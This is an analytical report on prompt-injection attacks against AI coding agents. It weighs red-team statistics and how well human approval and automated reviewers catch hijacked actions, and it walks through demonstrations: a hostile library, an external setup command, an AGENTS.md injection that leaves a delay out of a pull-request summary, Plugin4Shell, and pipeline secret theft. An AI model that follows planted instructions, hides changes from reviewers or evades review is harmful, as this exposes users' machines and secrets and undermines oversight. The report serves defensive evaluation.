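| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Automated review | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automated review | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 137 of 720 (19.03%) |

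For Codex, review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test provides much less evidence about the value of review in Claude Code, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% success rate without review covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 runs, and the drop from two to zero with review could easily be due to chance.

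In another test described in the same article, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, so these rates don't apply to normal use. But the misses suggest that the zero in the Trajectory Labs test was mostly due to the models.

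The comparison with Codex warrants caution. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for the test. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, without the protections in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the missing protections might have affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review about a week before Anthropic published the results.

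Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results. The attacks might therefore work better on other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the attacks that fooled Opus 4.7. A real attacker targeting Opus 5 would optimize attacks against Opus 5 instead.

### What zero successes can show

A rate of zero in a test is compatible with a true rate above zero. Let q be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The probability of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

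q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With n = 720, the upper bound is about 0.4%. A result of zero would have been quite unlikely if the true rate were higher.

This calculation assumes that the 720 runs are independent, but they are ten repeats of 72 scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario had the same outcome, the repeats would add no information, so n would be 72 and the bound about 4%, ten times higher. Testing three models doesn't help, since all three faced the same scenarios.

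The true figure is probably between these extremes, because repeated runs are similar but not identical. When the public competition's organizers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Statisticians often correct for this similarity by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 720 runs count as about 131 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 2.3%.

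Even 72 could be too high a value for n if many of the scenarios used the same trick. If there were only 20 distinct tricks, for example, the bound would be about 14%. The public competition shows that this can happen, since one template worked in half of its scenarios.

The 5.83% average success rate for Codex also does not show how the successes were spread across scenarios. They might have come from about four scenarios that worked every time or from 42 that each worked once. The first case would be much more useful to an attacker, who could find the reliable attacks and use only those.

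### Attackers who adapt

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack from outside this test set, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026. In three sets of five runs against Claude Code with Opus 5 and automated review, the attack reportedly worked three, three and four times. This doesn't contradict the result of zero, because the upper bounds above apply to another attack chosen in the same way as the 72, and Rehberger was free to choose a different kind.

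An attacker can also test attacks in advance and discard those that fail. Anyone can install Claude Code and try attacks on their own machine without harming or alerting a victim. Suppose each new idea has a 0.4% chance of producing a working attack. Someone who tries 100 independent ideas has about a 33% chance of finding at least one that works. If each idea has a 4% chance, that rises to about 98%. The attacker then uses only an attack that worked, which may succeed more than half the time. So the attack a victim faces can have a high success rate even if the average over a fixed set of attacks is low.

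A fixed test also gets easier over time as developers learn from published attacks, while attackers move on to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%. Their own competition had a similar result with Meta's SecAlign-70B, one of the 13 models tested. SecAlign training had stopped nearly every ECLIPSE attack, but the list of 2,679 successful attacks includes 217 against this model by people who could see its replies. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and attacks differed.

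In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of leveling off. Many of the successful attacks were variations on the same idea, so the number of different weaknesses found may have grown more slowly.

Neither test shows how well a complete product resists attackers who adapt their methods to it. The competition's participants could adapt, but the organizers had left out the products' safeguards. Trajectory Labs included most of the safeguards but used attacks made in advance for another model. A more informative test would measure how many hours and attempts skilled attackers need for their first reliable attack on the current version of Claude Code or Codex with every protection on.

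Commenting on the Trajectory Labs result, Willison wrote that Anthropic was "making big claims" and that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem. The test is good evidence that these Claude models have become much more resistant to ready-made attacks, which are probably what most users would face, but it is weak evidence of how well they would resist an attacker with a few weeks to target a particular company.

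### Injection results in system cards

AI developers usually publish a system card describing a new model's safety tests and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Those tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

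In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of that card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, but it measured this partly with a new benchmark, so comparing figures from successive cards doesn't reliably show how fast the models are improving.

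OpenAI and Google had published less detail by March 2026, when VentureBeat compared the three companies. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on two injection benchmarks, Agent JSK and PlugInject, but did not separate coding from other uses or report results for repeated attacks. Its earlier card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, which measures effort rather than success rate. Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvement over earlier models without giving a success rate. A model can improve a lot and still be easy to attack if its predecessor was very weak.

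Attack success rates can depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6%, and 100 attempts in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The gap at 100 attempts suggests that the model resists some attacks almost regardless of how often they are repeated, while others succeed after a few tries.

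Together with the public competition, this gives six very different figures for the same model:

| Figure for Claude Opus 4.5 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Competition attempts that caused harm and passed the check on concealment |
| 2.5% | Reruns of attacks that had already beaten some model |
| 4.7% | Single attempts on the benchmark of strong attacks |
| 33.6% | At least one success in ten attempts on that benchmark |
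| 35.1% | Competition scenarios in which any participant succeeded |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 attempts on that benchmark |

A company could truthfully advertise this model with the first figure, even though the last would justify criticism. A fair comparison of two models requires running the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts, the same definition of success and the same safeguards. The public competition came close to this, though participants chose where to spend their effort. Figures from different companies' cards do not meet these conditions.

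Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. For injection, the concern is that an agent might be more careful with a suspicious web page in a test than with a similar page during a programmer's ordinary work. Realistic scenarios, such as those built from real coding sessions, should reduce this difference.

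## How well people check what an agent asks to do

Approval prompts can defend against prompt injection because a planted instruction can change what the model tries to do without changing what the user wants. If a hijacked agent tries to upload a private file during a bug fix, the user should notice that the task involves no upload and refuse. This works only if the harness requires approval for the harmful action and the user can tell from the request that the action isn't part of the task.

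### Why long tasks make this harder

An agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times during a long task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work. One said that reviewing each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Nearly all of an agent's requests for approval are harmless. If one in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time and will rarely see a reason to start reading.

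The requests also show users very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80, the actions ran without a prompt because the user had allowed everything in advance. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. These reports can't show how often prompts work, since people seldom report an accident that a prompt prevented.

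Even an accurate description of an action may not show the user that something is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and some steps later the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the report to see the problem.

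In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that in several coding assistants, including Claude Code, an approval request could describe a different action from the one the user was approving. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model because the developer had chosen to trust the project folder and had then approved the edit.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

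In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

Testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review's block rate stayed flat.

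The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%), a lower rate than usual for them. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so adding an inattentive person to the automated check would have helped very little.

The testers were probably less careful in the test environment than they would be at work, because their own code was not at risk and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved would matter. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. It's also unclear how much programming they normally do, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart caption.

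The test used a swapped command instead of a real injection. The command was unrelated to the agent's earlier steps, which should make it easier to spot than an action that an injected agent has spent several steps preparing. It was also clearly dangerous, unlike the invoice report or the signing-key edit described earlier. People and the automated reviewer might both do worse against less obvious attacks.

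The decline over a session may have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Testers who saw 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been clicking quickly from the start. With one trial per person, we also can't tell whether one tester in seven checks reliably or every tester catches one dangerous command in seven. If some people check reliably, manual approval may work well for them.

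The scores count only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% has to be considered alongside how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions, which Anthropic measured separately. Anthropic also makes the reviewer and published the test in the article that announced automated review as the default. Still, to match the reviewer's rate, people working on their own code would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse as these testers were.

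### What users do outside a test

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

But the right approval rate depends on how many requests should be refused. If one in a thousand should be, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a user who approves 97% is refusing too many. Comparing this rate with the approval rate for plans doesn't show how well users check requests either, because users may reject a safe plan when they want the work done differently, but they seldom care how the agent lists the files in a folder.

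Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. In a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes. Manual review can catch a bad edit before it reaches anyone else, but it can't catch a data leak.

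Many users see few approval prompts or none. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. About 48% of terminal users have a very broad rule if these are shares of all terminal users, or about 24% if they are shares of those who wrote rules. A hijacked agent could do a lot of damage on these users' machines without triggering a prompt.

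Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

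These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions but flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in automated mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their mode, and people doing risky work on live systems may have preferred manual approval. Although the comparison comes from real work, it is therefore much weaker evidence than the test with 1,053 people.

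### Independent studies

Developers' own accounts partly agree with Anthropic's. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it won't help against an action that looks routine. People may overstate how careful they are, and the sample may not be typical because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and online forums.

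Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help people check an agent's requests. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different style of request. Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
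| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more context, but the improvement in the last row could be due to chance. They also took longer to decide. At these median speeds, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the log. Few people would spend an hour approving steps in a task they had delegated to save time.

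In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these on average.

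Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still required a prompt, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts, but here it didn't lead people to refuse more. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

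In both experiments, people caught a much larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. Even with the short description, Hossain's participants refused 45% of the bad requests. But the sessions had only 12 or 18 requests, and 39% to 50% of them were bad, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. A long coding task is much closer to Anthropic's setup in this respect, although nobody had injected the agent in that test.

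*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real injection. Its 303 participants worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, in most scenarios by planting text in something the agent read. The researchers asked participants afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, rather than asking them to approve each action. With a single disclaimer at the start, only 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

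In the two coding scenarios, IT professionals did no better than other participants. They noticed something wrong 0.0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for the others. The groups were too small to show that expertise makes people easier to fool. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for the groups that saw the three warnings, so it is hard to judge how much the stronger warnings helped.

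### How automated review compares

Claude Code's automated reviewer compares each risky action with what the user asked for and blocks actions that look dangerous and unauthorized. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't influence it directly. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the job. If the blocks continue, the harness goes back to asking the user.

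When Anthropic introduced this mode, it reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9–30%. A stricter first filter, used alone, missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, and Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

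In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's goal clear but not how much the agent could change or how much risk it could take. The system missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

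Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard tasks. They also tested an early version of the reviewer, which Anthropic has since strengthened. But unreviewed edits matter for injection, because sabotage such as the signing-key attack is an ordinary edit to a project file.

### Whether it should be the default

Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

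The best argument for making automated review the default is that most users were not reviewing carefully before. It gives people who bypass every prompt a check they didn't have, and probably gives people who approve by reflex a better one. It also suspends the broadest standing rules that let commands run unchecked, so those commands now go to the reviewer. Anthropic says that one customer, Gusto, adopted it because tired engineers were turning off all permission checks.

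The change may reduce protection for careful users. Anthropic's earlier post called it "arguably a regression" for people who check every action closely, and its August article still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users can switch back to manual approval, but a default mostly affects people who never change the setting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, objects that users can often avoid constant prompts only by accepting a model reviewer they have little or no control over. Claude Code does let users add rules about what the reviewer must block, but they have to know in advance what to forbid.

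A hijacked agent may also get more than one try. If it proposes three versions of a harmful action and each has an 11% chance of passing review, the chance that at least one passes is about 30% if the outcomes are independent, or less if the versions are similar.

Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results. He describes a malicious software package whose documentation presents a harmful download as a normal step before running the tests. An agent that follows the documentation appears to be doing what the user asked, and Willison doesn't see how any automated review could prevent this. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, so that safety depends less on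 a person or a model spotting the bad request.

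## Vulnerability demonstrations against current products

A vulnerability demonstration is a working attack that researchers build and run against a real product, often on their own machines. One success proves that an attacker could cause harm with the version and settings tested. It doesn't show how often the attack works, since researchers rarely report how many attempts failed, or that any criminal has used it.

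Demonstrations can also cover parts of a product that the red-team tests left out, such as plugins and automatic updates. To judge a demonstration, a reader needs to know what the attacker controlled, what the user had asked for, what the attack reached, what the user could see and how the vendor responded.

### Security review of a hostile library

Anthropic and OpenAI promote their agents for finding security flaws in outside code. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, showed that using agents for this work can give an attacker access.

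In Khlaaf and Milanov's demonstration, the attacker controlled the files of an open-source library, as someone who had broken into its repository would. The user asked only for a security test of the library. During the test, both Claude Code and Codex ran a malicious program from those files, which let the attacker run code of their choice on the user's machine. Khlaaf and Milanov did not try to steal data or escape from a sandbox.

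Claude Code and Codex ran as installed, with no added skills, plugins or MCP servers, and with automated review on. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex used GPT-5.5. The planted documentation made the program look like part of the project's security checks, so running it seemed to be part of the task. The documentation contained no openly harmful instruction.

The user saw a security review in progress and no request for approval. Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't see the files the agent has read, so it probably lacked the evidence that the program was suspicious. In some runs the agent had that evidence and went ahead anyway. Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it.

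Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about the attack, even though the companies' disclosure policies did not accept security reports of this kind.

Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they do not say how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Sonnet 5 had resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs test, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, while Khlaaf and Milanov designed their own. They developed the attack on Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

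An agent doing a security review has to read the code under review, so the usual advice to keep untrusted text away from agents doesn't help. Khlaaf and Milanov recommend that no agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. They doubt that a sandbox is enough, citing two past flaws in Claude Code's sandbox.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI draws a narrower conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees that training can't remove the weakness, but he blames setups that combine untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems with only a classifier as a guard. His view is close to Meta's Rule of Two, and the demonstration is consistent with it, since the same attack would have gained very little on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access.

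Isolation wouldn't make the agent's verdict reliable. Both agents judged the malicious program safe to run, and a company that trusted that judgment might install the library on machines that hold something valuable.

### A repository with no malicious code in it

The AI Now attack left a malicious program among the library's files, where a better scanner might have found it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes an attack that leaves no such program to find, which researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated in June 2026.

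The attacker controls a repository and a record elsewhere on the internet that holds the harmful command. The user has an agent such as Claude Code set up the project, and the project's setup scripts fetch the command when they run. The attacker then has a live connection to the computer with all the user's privileges, which can expose credentials and private settings. The user would see an ordinary setup error and the agent fixing it. The article reports no response from Anthropic.

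Code review, static analysis (using software to check code without running it) and the agent's own reading all miss this attack because they examine the repository, and the harmful part is outside it. The attacker can also change the outside record at any time, so even a check that followed the link and found nothing harmful would be valid only for that moment.

0DIN wants agents to show what a command will run instead of judging it by its text. To do this reliably, a harness would have to fetch any outside content, check it, and run that exact copy. Cutting off the network is simpler. By default, Codex gives commands no network access when it runs locally, which should stop the download. But setting up a new project often requires downloading packages, so the user or the automated reviewer may get a request for network access that looks reasonable.

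### A change missing from the pull request summary

In both of these cases, the attacker used the agent to run code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attacker who can already run code and uses the agent to extend the attack.

In one demonstration, the attacker controlled a dependency, an outside library that the project uses and whose code runs when Codex builds the project. The user asked Codex to change the greeting in a tiny program. During the build, the library wrote a new AGENTS.md file, and Codex followed the instructions in it. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program, as a harmless stand-in for real sabotage, and didn't mention the delay in its summary of the pull request, so the pull request appeared to contain only the requested change.

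Codex had no internet access during the task, but the attack didn't need to send anything out. The library wrote the file only when it detected that it was running inside Codex, so a developer who tested it on an ordinary machine would have seen nothing unusual.

OpenAI's response appears only in a summary that NVIDIA published on its page and labeled as AI-generated. According to the summary, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly add to the risk already posed by a compromised dependency.

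Teams rely on pull requests to catch bad changes before they enter a project. A reviewer gets a description of the change and a diff, which lists every line added or removed. The delay was in the diff, and the program was so small that anyone who opened the diff would have noticed it. In a change of two thousand lines, reviewers use the description to decide where to look, and here the agent that made the change also wrote the description. The description matched the request, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have found no problem.

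Having a second model summarize the pull request may not reveal the delay, because NVIDIA's planted instructions also had Codex leave a code comment to discourage other AI tools from mentioning it. A second model that reads this comment is not an independent check on the first. The comment also puts the attack at risk of discovery, since a human who reads it would probably be alarmed.

The malicious AGENTS.md might not appear in the pull request. In the demonstration, version control was not tracking it, so a reviewer who found the delay would still not know why the agent had added it. NVIDIA recommends watching AGENTS.md for unexpected changes and pinning each dependency to an exact version so that its author can't change it unnoticed.

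### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for agent plugins (add-on packages) review one version of each plugin and pin it with a 40-character code that identifies that version. Pinning works only if the software checks that it received the version it requested. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that researchers at Air Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified what they received.

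The attacker has to control a plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over, and can then substitute other code while the version pin still appears to hold. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the new code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any action from them. That code would run with the access of the employee using the agent, who would see only a normal installation of the approved version.

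Air found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. It was fixed in Claude Code version 2.1.179 and Codex version 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix adds a single check that the code on disk matches the pin.

In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the Plugin4Shell substitution depends on a misleading name that Bitbucket and privately run servers allow but GitHub does not. Air cites its own earlier research as evidence that attackers could gain the control they need. In one test, a plugin it had built spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also reported hijackings of 925 skills with a combined reach of 134,000 agents. Air calls the chain "proven end to end", but it demonstrated the parts separately, and neither figure measures how many machines Plugin4Shell exposed.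 Air also offers its own plugin marketplace and filter, which it says the flaw did not affect.

Datadog Security Labs found that once a user had marked a project as trusted in Codex or Claude Code, code from the repository could run before the user typed the first request. As with Plugin4Shell, the attack needed no response from the model, so it isn't prompt injection and would have worked even if the model ignored every planted instruction.

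### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases a software project. Some projects have added agents to their pipelines to review pull requests or sort incoming bug reports. This setup suits attackers because, on a public project, anyone may be able to start the agent by filing a bug report, and nobody is watching to approve its actions. The pipeline may also hold credentials that can change the project's code or publish a new release.

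*Comment and Control* (2026) reports an early case in which the title of one pull request, from an outsider with no special access, was enough to make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal their repositories' secrets.

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a broader set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He attacked the agents in the vendors' own public repositories. The attacker controlled only the text of a bug report or pull request. No user had asked for anything in particular, because the maintainers had set the agents to handle whatever came in. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, and Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, give the results for each product:

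| Agent | What the attack reached | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Control of the pipeline's machine, its files, and GitHub and Anthropic credentials | A series of patches |
| Gemini CLI | Credentials, with a possible route to the code that Google distributes to users | The maximum severity score of 10.0 and new trust rules for unattended use |
| Codex | An AGENTS.md file that carried the attacker's instructions into a second run with more privileges | Separate, isolated jobs, and a warning that AGENTS.md is untrusted input |

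The attacks became harder for maintainers to notice as Anthropic fixed one flaw after another. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged describes an attack in which the agent posted the stolen information in the public discussion, where a maintainer might read it the next morning. Anthropic's pipeline had more than twenty checks on commands. Each patch closed the hole Meged had reported, but he learned from it what the new rules permitted and found another way through. His last version sent the secrets out through Hugging Face, a legitimate site for sharing AI models, without connecting to an attacker's server or leaving logs. Mynavi News notes that this flaw is harder to exploit because the attacker has to misuse an outside service.

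Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He thinks paying for each bug separately suggests the problem is solved when the underlying weakness remains, though he doesn't accuse the company of bad faith or careless fixes.

The vendors fixed the flaws he reported, but SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations. These projects might be exposed, but the count doesn't show that anyone attacked them.

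### Which problems a patch can fix

Meged says prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in his attacks and that the vulnerabilities were in the harness. A harness fault is an ordinary software bug, so engineers can write and test a fix that protects everyone who installs it from that fault. Training can weaken the model's tendency to follow planted text, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and so far nobody has eliminated the tendency.

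Most of the demonstrations depend on the model's tendency, on a harness fault or on both:

| Case | Does the model have to follow planted text? | Is there a specific harness fault? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Yes | None identified |
| 0DIN | Yes, as ordinary setup instructions | None identified |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Arguably, since a library could write to AGENTS.md |
| Novee | Yes, to start the attack | Yes, a different one in each product |
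| Plugin4Shell | No | Yes, a missing check |

Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in Claude Code 2.1.179, but the AI Now attack worked on the later versions 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199. A user who had installed every update promptly would have been protected against Plugin4Shell but still exposed to the AI Now attack.

The line between the two depends partly on how the harness is designed. Nothing in Claude Code malfunctioned in the AI Now case, but a harness could block the attack by refusing to run any program that came with the code under review. The model would still be as easy to fool, and the agent could no longer run a library's own tests, which are useful in a security review.

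As a more general change, Meged proposes that the harness check safety again at the point where a result is used. Harnesses tend to classify something as safe early, and later parts of the system then rely on that classification where it no longer holds. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless until another part of the pipeline publishes the result. Checking again should catch many combinations of individually harmless steps, but someone still has to work out where each result can go, which gets harder as users add tools.

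### Who is responsible

OpenAI replied to NVIDIA that an attacker who controls a dependency can already run code in the project, so the agent adds little to what the attacker can do. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker can already run code. OpenAI's argument is convincing for the harm in the demonstration, a five-minute delay, because the malicious library was part of the finished program and could have caused the delay without Codex.

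NVIDIA answers that agents add a new dimension to the risk. But a new route matters only if it reaches something the old one didn't or is harder to notice, and both are plausible. A library used only for testing never becomes part of the finished product, but through an agent it could change the code that customers receive. That change would remain after someone discovered and removed the library, and it would have arrived in a pull request with an innocent description.

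A malicious library could try to edit the project's files directly, but its author would have to write a change that fits code they may never have seen. An agent can read the code and write a change that fits. NVIDIA's demonstration was too simple to test this difference. A better test would run the same malicious library with and without an agent, then compare what got into the finished product and how long reviewers took to notice. Until someone runs that test, OpenAI's conclusion seems right for this demonstration but too broad for compromised dependencies in general.

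The other cases differ in what the attacker could have done without the agent. In 0DIN's case, a person following the same setup instructions by hand would have run the same command, so the agent adds fairly little beyond speed and perhaps a lack of suspicion. In AI Now's case, the library itself never used the malicious program, so a developer could have read the code, or even installed and used the library, without running that program. The agent ran it when asked to inspect the code.

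Agents make the largest difference in build pipelines, because without one, a stranger's bug report is only text. Novee's attack on Codex, like NVIDIA's, planted instructions in AGENTS.md, but it started with a bug report instead of a compromised library. OpenAI's argument against NVIDIA therefore doesn't apply here, and OpenAI did change its workflow in response to Novee's attack.

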